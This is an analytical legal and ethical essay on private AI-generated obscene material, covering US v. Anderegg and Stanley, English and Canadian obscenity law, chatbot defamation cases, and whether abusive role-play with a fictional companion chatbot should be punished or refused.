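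The problem of proof has changed most since 2002. Under the laws that the Court upheld in *Ferber* and *Osborne*, prosecutors must show that a picture depicts a real child, and a defendant can now say that it came from an image generator. Police may also waste time looking for a child who does not exist. NCMEC received about 36.2 million reports in 2023 and flagged roughly 4,700 as involving generative AI, according to *Synthetic Abuse, Real Consequences* (2026), an article from the National Association of Attorneys General. That is about one report in 7,700, but 2023 was early in the spread of realistic image generators, and a count of reports doesn't measure the hours each one takes. The Supreme Court answered this problem by holding that the government may not suppress lawful speech as a means of suppressing unlawful speech, and its answer did not depend on how good the fakes were.

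The government had a better argument based on the statute's wording. The 1996 law had no obscenity requirement, whereas section 1466A covers only obscene images. A reason too weak to justify banning protected speech might still justify banning obscenity, which has no protection in a shop or on a website. But *Stanley* protects possession of even obscene material at home, so the government needed a reason as strong as the one in *Osborne*. The Seventh Circuit found that the Supreme Court had already rejected every reason the government gave.

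This last step is open to challenge. In 2002 the Justices considered whether those reasons justified a ban that covered much protected speech, including films and books with serious value. They did not consider whether the same reasons justified limiting the narrower right to keep obscenity at home. The Supreme Court could therefore uphold the possession ban in section 1466A without overruling either *Stanley* or *Free Speech Coalition*. A lower court has less freedom to draw that distinction when the government repeats its old arguments almost unchanged.

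### Interstate commerce

Before reaching those arguments, the court addressed two attempts to show that *Stanley* did not apply. In one, the government argued that *Stanley* covers only obscene material showing adults, citing a sentence from a 2008 Supreme Court decision that mentions "obscene material involving adults". The court thought this put too much weight on a passing phrase. It reasoned that the holding in *Stanley* depended on where the films were, not on what they showed.

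The other attempt matters more for AI services. To convict under section 1466A, prosecutors must prove a link to interstate or foreign commerce. They planned to show that Anderegg's laptop had crossed state lines and that he had downloaded Stable Diffusion from the internet. The government therefore argued that the possession charge punished him for using interstate commerce to get the images, not just for having them at home. The Supreme Court has repeatedly held that *Stanley* gives nobody a right to buy obscene material or to move it between states.

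The Seventh Circuit rejected this for three reasons. First, Congress has no general power to punish crime, so it usually brings federal offences within its authority by requiring a link to interstate commerce. That link normally has nothing to do with what makes the conduct wrong. Second, as the trial judge had observed, the films in *Stanley* had almost certainly crossed state lines too, and this had not mattered. Third, the government conceded at oral argument that it would prove the possession charge solely by showing that Anderegg had the images at home.

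Almost every computer contains parts from another state or country. Had the court ruled that this was enough to defeat *Stanley*, the federal government could have punished possession of nearly any obscene digital file, and the right would have survived mainly for things people made by hand from local materials.

### The judges' unease

The panel followed precedent despite "some misgivings" about applying a 2002 decision to today's image generators. It held that lower courts must obey the Supreme Court even when they think it misguided, and it cited the Court's 2025 remark that precedents do not lapse merely because technology has changed.

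Lee wrote a concurrence, which Judge Kolar joined, asking the Supreme Court for guidance if a suitable case arises. He pointed out that two Justices had foreseen the difficulty of proving that images show real children. Clarence Thomas wrote in 2002 that if technology ever made such proof impossible, the government might have a compelling interest in regulating a narrow category of lawful speech, and Sandra Day O'Connor had a similar worry. Lee cited evidence that technology may now have reached that point, including a warning that offenders can disguise photographs of real abuse to look computer-generated.

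He also raised an argument the government had not made. Researchers have found hundreds of CSAM images in a major dataset used to train image generators. If demand for AI images increased demand for real ones as training material, AI images would contribute to the harm to real children that decided *Osborne*. Lee acknowledged that the record contained too little evidence to evaluate this. The argument would require evidence that developers or users seek out such material for training, because a developer who collects it accidentally from the web does not necessarily pay anyone to produce more. It would also apply only to some models, which makes it an awkward basis for banning every obscene picture of an imaginary child, including drawings.

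Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *7th Circuit affirms First Amendment bars criminal count* (2026), a post on a blog about AI litigation, predicted that the case would probably reach the Supreme Court. Public reports up to early December 2026 mention no petition for rehearing or for Supreme Court review. The ordinary 90-day period for seeking that review ended on 23 November, but the government may still have time, because a Justice can extend the period by up to 60 days and a timely rehearing petition would restart it.

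Commentators disagree about what the Supreme Court should do with the exception for the home. Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, argues that the decision shows why the Court needs to clarify the law for generative AI. Candeub (2026), in *Restoring Obscenity Regulation in an Internet Age*, wants a broader revival of obscenity regulation. He is encouraged by the Court's ruling upholding a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to check visitors' ages. That law keeps children away from material that adults remain free to see, so the ruling is weak evidence that the Justices would let the state punish an adult for what he keeps at home.

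The ruling binds federal courts in only three states. Legislatures elsewhere have considered bans on possession, which could face the same objection. Reason's *A Constitutionally Dubious California Bill Would Ban Possession of AI-Generated Child Pornography* raised it against a 2024 bill drafted to cover only obscene images. That limit satisfies *Miller* but does not resolve the objection under *Stanley*, which protects private possession of obscene material at home.

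### Making an image and keeping it

Anyone who generates a picture on their own laptop possesses it as soon as the program saves the file. According to Quimbee's *United States v. Anderegg*, Anderegg asked the trial judge, James Peterson, to dismiss both the production and the possession charge. He claimed a right to "possess and produce obscene material in his own home" (quoted in The Independent). Peterson dismissed only the possession charge. The government appealed that dismissal, but a defendant generally can't appeal a refusal to dismiss until he has been convicted. The Seventh Circuit therefore never ruled on whether the government may punish production at home.

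Prosecutors may therefore try Anderegg for producing an image at home in November 2023, but not for possessing it there. If courts eventually uphold the production charge, the right in *Stanley* will do little to protect people who generate images, because generating an image would count as producing it. The right would mainly help people who got their images from someone else, though prosecutors could try to charge them with receiving the images.

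A prosecutor can defend the distinction by citing the wording of *Stanley*, which covers "mere possession". The Supreme Court has since called the right narrow and declined to extend it to selling, importing or carrying obscene material. Making an image also differs from keeping one because it creates a file that the maker can copy and send. An image generator can produce hundreds of these files, and only the maker's own restraint prevents him from sharing them. Prosecutors allege that Anderegg did share such images, though on an earlier date.

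The defence can persuasively reply that the Court refused to extend *Stanley* in cases about obscene material that moved through commerce or between people. A picture that someone makes and keeps at home does neither. The only interstate elements in Anderegg's case were his laptop and the software, and the Seventh Circuit thought these irrelevant to the possession charge. It is also not obvious why the state should have more power over a man who draws a picture for himself than over one who watches a stranger's film. In *Stanley*, the Court denied the state control over what a person reads and watches alone, and making something for oneself is at least as close to private thought as reading or watching. The Ohio judge who threw out the charges over Brian Dalton's journal in 2004 reasoned similarly about writing.

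The defence argument seems stronger in principle for images that never leave the house, although the wording of the precedents favours the prosecution. A maker might share the images, but so might anyone who owns a digital copy, and distribution is already a separate crime. A court that accepted the production charge would need to explain why the risk of sharing justifies punishing the maker but not the owner.

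### The same prompt on a company's computers

*Anderegg* does not decide the case of a user in the same room who types the same prompt into a hosted image generator whose computers are in another state. Any answer is an inference from older decisions.

When someone makes a picture with a local model, the laptop and the software may have crossed state lines, but the picture has not. A hosted model sends the picture to the user over an interstate network, so a prosecutor could charge the user with receiving obscene material or causing its transport instead of possessing it.

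Three decisions support such a charge:

- In *United States v. Orito* (1973), the Supreme Court held that Congress may stop people from using the channels of interstate commerce to spread obscene material, and that *Stanley* does not protect its transport.
- In *United States v. 12 200-Foot Reels of Super 8mm. Film* (1973), it held that the government may block imports of obscene material even when the importer wants it only for private use.
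- In *United States v. Whorley* (2008), the Fourth Circuit applied the same reasoning to a man who had received obscene material on a computer. It distinguished *Stanley* because the charge concerned the movement of the material and not its mere possession.

The prosecution's best argument is that these cases have already rejected a defence of private use. According to *12 200-Foot Reels*, a right to possess obscene material at home does not create a right "to have someone sell or give it to others". An operator that generates a picture for a subscriber delivers it to the user's home, often for money, much as a mail-order firm would. The Seventh Circuit did not question these precedents, but distinguished them because none expressly addressed possession at home in itself, which implies that they still govern the movement of obscene material.

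The user's best argument is that this reasoning would leave almost nothing of *Stanley*. The man in that case had not made his films, so he must have got them somehow, and the Court based his right partly on a "right to receive information and ideas". Most of what people now watch at home arrives over a network as they watch it. If the government can always charge them with receiving it, they have a right to keep obscene material but hardly any lawful way to get it. The Court also justified controlling commerce as a way to stop obscene material from spreading. A picture generated for one person, which nobody else asked for or sees, does not spread as a shipment of films might.

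As the law stands, the prosecution has the better case on a charge of receipt or transport. The user is right that the precedents are hard to reconcile, but that was already true in 1973, and the Court accepted the result. Lower courts that felt bound to follow *Free Speech Coalition* despite misgivings would presumably feel equally bound by *Orito* and *12 200-Foot Reels*. The user could still argue that he received nothing that existed before his request, since the operator's software made the picture only because he asked for it. This may help against a charge of receipt, but it makes him look more like a producer.

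A possession charge would be harder for the prosecution, at least if the user had saved the picture on his own computer at home. *Anderegg* suggests that how the file got there would not matter. But the operator's log may hold the only copy. The Seventh Circuit read *Stanley* as a rule about the home, and a server in another state is not the user's home, even if he can open the file only from his bedroom. If *Stanley* instead protects private thought from state control, the server's location should be irrelevant. The 1969 decision contains support for both readings, and the Court had no reason to choose between them because the films and the viewer were in the same house.

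On the stricter reading, the law would give more protection to someone with the skill to run a model at home than to someone who uses a commercial website. Prosecutors say that Anderegg added components to his copy of Stable Diffusion so that it could depict genitals. A hosted service can block such requests and notice when a user keeps making them, so the person under less supervision would have the stronger constitutional right. This has some logic, because the state can learn about the hosted user without entering his house. But two people who make the same picture and show it to nobody could face different criminal liability depending on whether the model runs at home or on a company's computer.

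Juries have begun to convict people who used hosted image generators, but not in a case that settles the question. In June 2026 a federal jury in Springfield, Missouri, found a man guilty of offences that included producing obscene images with AI. The Justice Department (2026) reported that he had used an image-generation website to depict female celebrities as minors. He also had child pornography showing real children. Because his case involved real people throughout, it differs from that of someone who asks a website for a wholly invented figure.

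Prosecutors in Anderegg's district also use the law against transporting obscene material. A man there pleaded guilty in December 2024 to taking it across state lines twice and received 100 months in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Repeat Sex Offender Sentenced to 8 Years For Transporting Child Pornography*.

Few solitary users are likely to face such charges if their images show only adults. Kinsley (2026), in *The Myth Revisited*, examined obscenity prosecutions from 2015 to 2025 and found that federal cases against producers of adult material had nearly disappeared. Federal prosecutors now use the obscenity statutes mainly to supplement child pornography cases. A later administration could change this enforcement choice without any change in the law.

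## When telling one person counts as publishing

English obscenity law depends on whether a text has reached another person, and it has no equivalent of the rule in *Stanley* about the home. Writing an obscene story is not in itself an offence, but publishing one is, and showing it to a single person can count as publishing it.

### A private chat in an English court

The leading case is the Court of Appeal's *R v GS* (2012). A team supervising a registered sex offender found nine chat logs on his computer in which he and an unidentified person had exchanged fantasies about the sadistic sexual abuse of young children. The prosecution charged him with nine counts of publishing an obscene article under the Obscene Publications Act 1959. It accepted that the events were imaginary, and it had no evidence that anyone outside the conversation had seen it. It argued that he published each comment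 by sending it, and used the logs only as evidence of what he had typed.

The trial judge stopped the case. He compared the chat to two people sharing fantasies alone in a room, which he called revolting but not a crime. The Court of Appeal reversed his ruling and allowed a new trial, because it thought he had treated two separate questions as one.

The first question was whether GS had published anything. Under the Act, people publish an article if, among other things, they sell, give or lend it, or transmit electronically stored data. One recipient is enough. The second question was whether the comments were obscene, meaning that they tended to "deprave and corrupt" the people likely to read them. Since GS had only one likely reader, the jury would have to consider the effect on that reader alone. It did not matter that the reader probably shared his tastes, because the House of Lords had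 held in 1972 that the Act also protects people who are already corrupt from becoming more so.

The court added that Parliament could have had no sensible reason to exempt obscene material just because it had only one reader, since that reader might be a young child. But Parliament could protect a child reader without punishing two adults who both want the conversation. Ormerod and Laird (2021) point out in their textbook chapter, *Obscene communication and publication offences*, that the court did not consider whether such a conversation ought to be criminal at all. They also cite a European case about a pornographic film shown in a private room of a sex shop, where prosecution was disproportionate because the audience had chosen to be there and access was restricted.

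Another objection concerns the word "stored". The legal scholar Alisdair Gillespie argued in *Obscene conversations, the internet and the criminal law* (2014) that some messaging services hold a message only for the moment it takes to deliver it. As Ormerod and Laird summarise his argument, the sender of such a message transmits no stored data, so the Act does not apply. This argument would be of little help to a defendant who used a hosted chatbot that logs its conversations.

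The Crown Prosecution Service still cites *GS* in its guidance, *Obscene Publications*, for the proposition that one recipient is enough. The guidance also states that material need not be sexual to be obscene, although it advises caution in such cases. The story of the tortured neighbour could therefore fall under the English Act if it tended to make serious violence seem normal or glorious, but it would not meet the American test because it has no sexual content. The maximum sentence under the Act is five years. The solicitors JD Spicer Zeb describe a client who had encouraged sexual offences in a text chat with a casual partner she had met online. They advised her to plead guilty, and she received an eight-month suspended sentence.

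Other English offences set different thresholds. The offence of stirring up racial hatred by publishing material requires publication to the public or a section of the public. The Court of Appeal considered that requirement in *R v Sheppard & Whittle* (summarised by the barristers at 5RB). By contrast, section 127 of the Communications Act 2003 applies to anyone who sends a grossly offensive or obscene message over a public network. *Private conversations and standards of propriety* (Rowbottom, 2025) examines a decision that applied the section to a closed conversation between consenting adults. Since the section requires only sending, not publication, a prosecutor could argue that it covers a prompt that no human reads. A court might doubt that Parliament had prompts to a machine in mind.

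### Created alone and held alone

In *R. v. Sharpe* (2001), the Supreme Court of Canada had to decide what the state may do about material that only its author sees. The case concerned a ban on possessing child pornography, which covered pictures of imaginary children as well as real ones, and writing that encouraged sexual offences against children. All nine judges upheld the ban, but six read two exceptions into it. One protects written or visual material "created by the accused alone, and held by the accused alone", exclusively for personal use. The court's example was a teenager's confidential diary. The other protects certain private recordings of lawful sexual activity.

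The six judges thought that punishing people for their own private writing came very close to punishing thought and would do little to protect children. Nobody abuses a child to produce such writing, and because the ideas were the writer's own, putting them on paper is unlikely to change the writer's attitudes much. The judges conceded that someone else might get hold of the material, but considered the risk small. The other three judges would have allowed no exception. They thought such material could reinforce paedophiles' distorted beliefs and feed their fantasies whoever had written it.

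The exception ends as soon as the author intends anything beyond private use, and it never covers printing or publishing. But it covers making the material as well as possessing it, since otherwise a person could lawfully keep a text but go to prison for writing it. Steven Anderegg is in a similar position under American law, because a court dismissed the possession charge against him but the production charge still stands.

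The Court described the protected material as "confined to a single person in its creation, possession and intended audience". A story that someone writes with a hosted chatbot may not be confined to that person in any of these ways.

The difficulty over creation arises even with a local model. If "alone" means without another person, a user who writes with a model is still alone. OpenAI made a related argument against a libel claim when, according to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI*, it called ChatGPT "a private drafting tool" that helps users create content they own. But a user can own the words by contract without having thought of them. Someone who types one line and gets back a page is reading something they did not imagine. It is then less convincing to assume, as the Court did, that private writing leaves its author's attitudes unchanged. The exception fits better when the writer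 directs every scene than when the writer keeps asking the model to go on.

Possession is a greater problem for users of hosted models, because the operator has a copy. The Criminal Law Notebook, a Canadian legal reference work, states that only the creator and the people depicted may possess material under the private-use exception. In *R. v. Barabash* (2015), a case about the exception for recordings, the Supreme Court of Canada linked private use to privacy and control over a recording's creation, use and continuing possession. A user who cannot make the operator delete a flagged chat lacks that control.

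Operators check users' text for misuse and train models on it, which weakens the argument that they merely store it, as a bank stores the contents of a safe-deposit box. Under the wording of *Sharpe*, a hosted story probably falls outside the exception, while a story written with a local model arguably qualifies.

### Defamation by chatbot

In defamation law, too, showing a statement to one person can count as publishing it, as long as that person is not its subject. Reputation depends on what other people think, so a lie that only its victim reads does not damage it. The recent AI cases concern statements made by the chatbot, so the company is the alleged publisher and the user is the audience, the reverse of their roles when a company logs a user's messages.

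*Walters v. OpenAI* began when the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. ChatGPT falsely replied that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Riehl was the only known recipient, and within 90 minutes he knew the claim was false. Walters sued in Georgia. According to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that its output was not a publication, and the judge refused without explanation.

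OpenAI won in May 2025 for other reasons. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, recounts that the court found a reasonable reader in Riehl's position, who had seen repeated warnings about errors, would not have taken the text as fact. Walters also failed to show that OpenAI was at fault, and he admitted that he had suffered no actual damage. The case is therefore only weak authority for treating text shown to one user as published, but it doesn't support the opposite view.

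The Delaware Superior Court addressed publication in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), though only at an early stage of the case. The activist Robby Starbuck alleged that Google's AI tools had generated false accusations of sexual assault and a false criminal record. Google objected that he had not shown who had received the statements. In July 2026 the court allowed the case to continue, holding that he did not yet need to name the recipients. He had alleged that two people approached him about what they had read, and that, according to output from Google's AI, it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. The court had to assume at this stage that the figure might be true. At trial, a chatbot's output about its own record would be weak evidence, and Starbuck will need evidence that actual people read the statements.

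On 28 May 2026, a Munich court issued a preliminary injunction against false claims about two publishers in the AI summaries above Google's search results, according to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* (2026). UTS (2026), an Australian university, reports that the court considered Google directly responsible for the summaries. The court did not have to consider whether showing a claim to a single private reader counts as publishing it.

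In England, the threshold for publication in defamation is low, but under the Defamation Act 2013 claimants must also show that the statement has caused or is likely to cause serious harm to their reputation. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, expects claimants to struggle if the only reader did not believe the statement. Obscenity law does not require proof of harm. In *GS*, the prosecution only had to show that the messages tended to corrupt the person who read them.

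Suppose a user types a false accusation against a real neighbour into a chatbot. The Delaware court's elements of defamation include a third party's understanding that the statement is defamatory. A server that stores the accusation does not understand it in the relevant sense, but a contractor who reviews the chat might, especially if it names the neighbour. The user's liability could then depend on whether the company happened to pick that chat for review, which the user would probably never learn.

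### Is the operator an audience?

People in many jobs handle other people's words, but not all of them are an audience. A company may be able to read a text without anyone there reading it, and someone there may read it without being the person the writer is addressing. Access, reading and being addressed often go together, but a chatbot operator combines them in an unusual way.

| Third party | Able to read the text? | Does anyone there read it? | Does the writer address them? |
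|---|---|---|---|
| Postal carrier | Only by opening the envelope | Normally not | No |
| Photo laboratory | Yes | Staff may see the prints while making them | Only to place the order |
| Editor | Yes | Yes | Yes, to improve the text |
| Confidant | Yes | Yes | Yes, so that the confidant will know |
| Chatbot operator | Usually | Software checks chats, and people read some | The user addresses the model |

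One can argue that a logged chat is a communication to the company because the prompt goes no further than the operator's systems, whereas a letter passes through the post on its way to somebody else. If the user is communicating with anyone, it must be the operator, because the model is not a legal person. Like an editor, the operator supplies wording, suggests directions and refuses some requests, under rules its staff wrote. It also keeps the conversation for its own purposes and tells users that people may read it. If courts treat a chatbot's replies as the company's statements to the user, as the Munich court did with Google's summaries, it seems odd to deny that the user's prompts are statements to the company.

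Defenders of the user can answer that an operator is like a carrier rather than a reader in the respect that matters, since in most cases nobody there reads what the user wrote. The operator can still be responsible for the reply, just as a bank is responsible for a letter that its computer sends automatically, even if no employee has seen the form that prompted it. Users also don't write their fantasies for the company's staff. Those who role-play with a companion chatbot may confide in the character but hold things back because of the company, as some of Chiu and Foote's interviewees did. That would make little sense if they regarded the character and the company as the same listener.

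Someone who reads a message is not necessarily its audience. A writer does not publish a letter to the postal worker who opens and reads it. In *R. v. Cole*, a Canadian case available on vLex, a school's technician found nude photographs of a student on a teacher's work laptop. The Ontario Court of Appeal held that the teacher still had a reasonable expectation of privacy against the state in his personal use of the laptop. The ruling shows that a technician's access to a person's files does not automatically entitle everyone else to see them, though it concerned who may search, not what people may possess.

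For most chats, the reply is more convincing. The usual reasons for treating publication strictly all depend on somebody seeing the material, and nobody sees an unopened log, although a leak could change that. The company's argument is stronger when users do address its staff, for instance by sending a conversation to customer support. It is also stronger against the claim that the operator is a mere carrier, because carriers don't write half of the messages they deliver.

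Ormerod and Laird report that in *R v Taylor* (1995) a photo developer printed obscene photographs and returned them to the customer who had brought in the film. The Court of Appeal held that this was publication, even though only the customer received the prints. By the same reasoning, an operator that generates an obscene story could publish it by sending it to the user who asked for it. The Act gives a defence to people who can prove that they never looked at the material and had no good reason to think it obscene. An operator could hardly use this defence if its own classifier had flagged the chat.

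It is less clear whether the *user* publishes by typing the story. Sending it to the operator's server may count as transmitting stored data, and under *GS* the number of recipients is irrelevant. But the prosecution would still have to show that the text tended to corrupt someone likely to read it, which it could not do if nobody at the company was likely to read it. If a reviewer was, the defence could cite a 1963 case in which the court quashed convictions for selling obscene articles to two police officers, because there was no evidence that the articles could corrupt them. A reviewer who reads violent fiction as part of the job seems more like those officers than like GS's correspondent. Disgusting the reviewer would not count as corruption under the Act.

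Counting reviewers as likely readers would also have a perverse result. Operators look hardest at chats that their classifiers flag, so the worse a fantasy is, the more likely it is that a person will read it. A man who typed his fantasy into a chatbot could become a publisher because the company was checking for misuse, even though he would have published nothing by writing the same words in a notebook.

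## Abusive role-play that depicts no real person

Suppose a man uses a companion chatbot most evenings to role-play abusing an adult character he calls Mia, who isn't based on any real person. He insults and threatens her, makes her beg, and sometimes describes beating her, while the model writes her replies. He doesn't show the text to anyone.

American law would mostly permit his role-play. Violent material without sexual content is not legally obscene, and in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) the Supreme Court refused to create a new exception to the First Amendment for violent material, even in games sold to children. But many people think that what he does is wrong or dangerous, for different reasons.

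A company needs less justification for refusing to write Mia's lines than a state needs for banning the role-play. A criminal ban would apply to the man on every service and on his own computer, and would threaten him with prison. A company's refusal denies him only its own product, though the difference shrinks if every large operator refuses the same thing. The company also cannot enforce its refusal without some check on what he types.

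### How common such role-play is

Nobody has a reliable count of people like this man. Operators' own studies suggest that role-play makes up a small share of use on general chatbots. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) classified messages from about 1.1 million conversations and put 0.4% under games and role-play. ChatGPT's users were then sending about 18 billion messages a week, so 0.4% would be about 70 million messages a week, most of them presumably harmless. Anthropic's *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship* (2025) found romantic or sexual role-play in fewer than 0.1% of conversations, but Anthropic forbids erotic chats, so people who want them have reason to go elsewhere.

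The share is much higher where users face fewer restrictions. WildChat is a collection of conversations from people who used ChatGPT free and without an account, in return for letting researchers keep the text. The Washington Post estimated in 2024 that about 7% of a sample of these conversations concerned sex. OpenRouter, a company that passes developers' requests to many models, reported in *State of AI* (2025) that role-play accounted for more than half of the text its customers processed with open-weight models. Because that figure measures text rather than people, a few users with very long stories could account for much of it.

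Accidental leaks show some of what people write when they expect no audience. In 2025 the security firm UpGuard found misconfigured servers leaking users' prompts onto the open internet. It collected 952 messages, which contained 108 stories or role-play scenarios. Five of the scenarios involved children. The sample is tiny and comes only from misconfigured servers, so it shows that such use exists but not how common it is.

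*Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026) cites more than 20 million monthly users for Character.ai, where people talk to invented characters. It also cites a report that nearly a third of young men say they have dated an AI partner. Neither figure distinguishes affectionate use from cruel use. Self-reports would probably miss much of the cruelty, since some people Ma and colleagues tried to recruit were ashamed to discuss even a loving relationship with a chatbot.

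### Effects on later conduct

If playing out cruelty made the man more likely to hurt someone, even Mill's harm principle could justify interfering. The closest well-studied activity is playing violent video games. In *Does Playing Violent Video Games Cause Aggression?* (2019), Kühn and colleagues randomly assigned adults to play Grand Theft Auto V every day for two months, play the peaceful game The Sims 3, or play nothing. Questionnaires and computer tests of aggression, empathy and related traits showed no significant effect of the violent game among the 77 participants analyzed.

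Studies of teenagers have produced conflicting results on whether violent games are linked to aggression. Prescott, Sargent and Hull (2018) combined 24 studies that followed more than 17,000 young people over time. Those who played violent games became slightly more physically aggressive than others, even after adjusting for how aggressive they were at the start. The standardised effect was about 0.08, which would explain less than 1% of the variation between players. Przybylski and Weinstein (2019) found no link among 1,004 British 14- and 15-year-olds. They fixed their analysis in advance, took the violence of each game from official ratings, and asked the teenagers' carers about aggression.

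Sexual fantasies about force are too common to identify dangerous people. When Joyal, Cossette and Lapierre (2015) surveyed 1,516 adults, mostly in Quebec, about 22% of the men and 11% of the women said they had fantasised about forcing someone to have sex. Studies of convicted offenders often find such fantasies too, but they sample people who have already acted, so they provide little evidence about the many people who have these fantasies and never act on them.

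Pornography research has the same difficulty with cause and effect. Wright, Tokunaga and Kraus (2016) combined 22 studies from seven countries and found that people who watched more pornography reported more sexual aggression. In a later meta-analysis, Ferguson and Hartley (2022) found no convincing link for non-violent pornography and a weak one for violent pornography. They could not tell whether violent pornography makes people aggressive or aggressive people seek it out. The same doubt would apply to any survey that compared people like Mia's user with people who are kind to their chatbots.

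Some users defend abusive role-play as a safe outlet for anger, but the evidence for this is poor. In Bushman (2002), 600 students received harsh criticism of an essay they had written. Some then hit a punching bag while thinking about the person who had insulted them. They ended up angrier than students who had sat quietly, and gave that person louder blasts of noise when they had the chance. A man who rehearses a grievance in role-play might likewise do himself no good, though blasting someone with noise in a laboratory is much milder than assault.

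None of these experiments involved an AI companion that remembers its user, writes new replies to him and adapts to what he enjoys. Research on chatbots has concentrated on other outcomes. The largest early trial, by Fang and colleagues (2025), followed 981 people for four weeks and measured loneliness, socialising and emotional dependence.

Researchers would struggle to detect an increase in serious violence, the outcome that matters most, even in a trial of cruel role-play. Suppose that one adult in 1,000 commits a serious assault in a year and that abusive role-play doubles the risk. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 23,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A study of 77 people can rule out a large general change in temper, but it can't rule out an increase in rare acts of serious violence.

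The evidence is therefore too weak to justify a criminal ban on everyone. The judges in *Anderegg* also found the research on virtual images inconclusive, and in *Brown* the Supreme Court dismissed studies that showed correlations and very small effects. Mill's exception for men who have been violent when drunk would at most support restricting users with a similar history. A company can reasonably be more cautious, because wrongly losing Mia harms a user less than wrongly going to prison. But the weak evidence gives a company little reason to report the user to anyone.

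### What cruelty to Mia says about the man

Another objection is that abusive role-play may harden the user, whatever he does later. Kant held that people have no duties directly to animals, but that someone who is cruel to animals becomes hard in dealing with people. Kate Darling, a researcher on human-robot interaction, applied this to machines in *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots* (2016), suggesting that societies might protect robots that people treat as companions, much as they protect animals, because of what abusing them might do to people.

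Darling had seen how readily people form such attachments. At a workshop in 2013, she and a colleague gave groups of participants small robot dinosaurs, let them play for an hour and then asked them to torture and destroy the robots. The participants refused. One man eventually took a hatchet to a robot, but only after the organisers threatened to destroy them all. The workshop showed that decent people hesitate to hurt a lifelike machine, but it did not show that people who hurt one become less decent.

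Kant's version of the argument is a prediction about behaviour, so it needs the evidence that is missing above. Philosophers of virtue don't need that evidence, because they hold that taking pleasure in Mia's humiliation is already a bad way to be, even if the man treats every real person well. In *Virtue and Vice in Our Relationships with Robots* (2021), Robert Sparrow argued that kindness to a robot does not make anyone kind, but cruelty to one can still reveal a cruel person. His reason was that virtue requires a correct understanding of the situation and vice does not.

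A novelist may spend months inventing a character's torment, and nobody concludes that she is cruel. Defenders of the virtue argument can answer that the novelist describes cruelty, while the man who role-plays abuse enjoys inflicting it. That difference is real, but it lies in his attitude, which a log may not show. The same words could come from a woman writing as the husband who beat her. Two people who enjoy scenes of domination may also understand them as play, and one of Ma and colleagues' interviewees described her AI partner as her submissive.

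In *The Gamer's Dilemma* (2009), the philosopher Morgan Luck asked why most players see nothing wrong with committing murder in a game but would condemn a game in which they molest a child. Neither act has a victim, so if that makes the murder acceptable, it should make the molestation acceptable too. Anyone who wants to keep both judgements needs a morally relevant difference between the acts. Luck considered several, including the chance that players would go on to commit the real act, and thought none succeeded.

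Philosophers have offered at least three replies:

- Christopher Bartel (2012) argued that virtual child abuse is a kind of child pornography and harms women by making inequality sexually exciting. Luck and Nathan Ellerby (2013) objected that a game could include the act without showing it pornographically.
- Rami Ali (2015) thought that the purpose of play matters more than the kind of act. Either act may be acceptable when it serves a story, and either is wrong when the player simulates it for its own sake.
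- Jens Kjeldgaard-Christiansen (2020) traced the difference to assumptions about motive. People suppose that a player who kills wants to win, but that one who molests wants to molest.

Ali's reply fits text role-play best, because a chatbot sets no goals that would explain a player's violence. The man's scenes resemble fiction if they develop a plot in which Mia escapes or takes revenge, but look more like simulation if he repeats the same beating every night. The reply also explains why repetition troubles people more than a single gruesome scene. But long stories contain repetition too, and someone who read only one page of the log could easily misjudge it.

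*Robotic Rape and Robotic Child Sexual Abuse* (2017), by the legal philosopher John Danaher, makes a tentative case for criminalising both acts, on the ground that enjoying them shows bad character, either an immoral desire or a disturbing insensitivity to what the act means to others. The argument assumes that the law may sometimes punish conduct because it is immoral, even if it harms nobody else. It also concerns physical robots and only the gravest acts. Extending it to a typed insult would let the state judge people's motives from their fantasies, with no act outside the fantasy to check the judgement against.

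### Shared morality

Danaher's premise was the subject of a famous British dispute. In a 1959 lecture, the judge Patrick Devlin attacked the Wolfenden committee's idea that private morality is outside the law's business. He argued that a society consists partly of shared moral ideas and falls apart without them. Since it may protect itself against treason, he reasoned, it may also protect those ideas, and no theory can define in advance a kind of immorality that the law must leave alone. In practice, though, he thought the law should tolerate as much freedom as society can survive, respect privacy where possible, and step in only when ordinary people, such as a jury, would feel real disgust and indignation.

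The man's conversations with Mia would probably disgust many jurors. Devlin might add that scale matters. He observed that one man who gets drunk at home every night is no threat to society, but that society would be different if a quarter or half of the population did so. A companion service with 20 million users could in principle spread a habit far more quickly than private vice spread in 1959.

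H. L. A. Hart, the Oxford legal philosopher, replied to Devlin in *Law, Liberty, and Morality* (1963). He agreed that a society needs some shared morality, such as rules against violence, but saw no evidence that private departures from other moral rules destroy it. He compared Devlin's claim to the emperor Justinian's belief that homosexuality caused earthquakes. If Devlin meant instead that a society is identical to its present morality, then any moral change would replace one society with another, and the claim would prove nothing.

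Hart also held that the law cannot protect people from the distress of merely knowing what others do in private, because being free to do only what nobody objects to is not liberty. This point matters more when the operator keeps a log. In Devlin's day, neighbours usually had no way to know what a man did alone, but a record of his fantasies gives them something to be indignant about. If indignation justified punishment, collecting the record would help to create the offence.

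Hart has the better argument about punishment. Devlin's most persuasive point is about scale, but it becomes a claim about harm, and needs evidence, once someone specifies what a nation of nightly abusers would do to its families or children. Hart's case against coercion does not oblige anyone to help produce the material. A printer may turn down a book that disgusts him, and an operator may decline to write Mia's screams because its staff or customers find them repugnant.

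### Does privacy shield abuse here too?

The dispute between Hart and Devlin did not address Catharine MacKinnon's objection that domestic privacy hides men's abuse of women. In her essay *Privacy v. Equality* (1987), she described the right to privacy as men's right to be let alone "to oppress women one at a time". Where a husband already has power over his wife, she may appear to consent because she is afraid.

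No woman is in Mia's position. Nobody in the flat is afraid or trapped, so MacKinnon's argument about the home gives no reason to search the man's conversations. The argument would apply if he also abused a partner he lived with. The abuse would then justify intervening, and his chats might be evidence of it.

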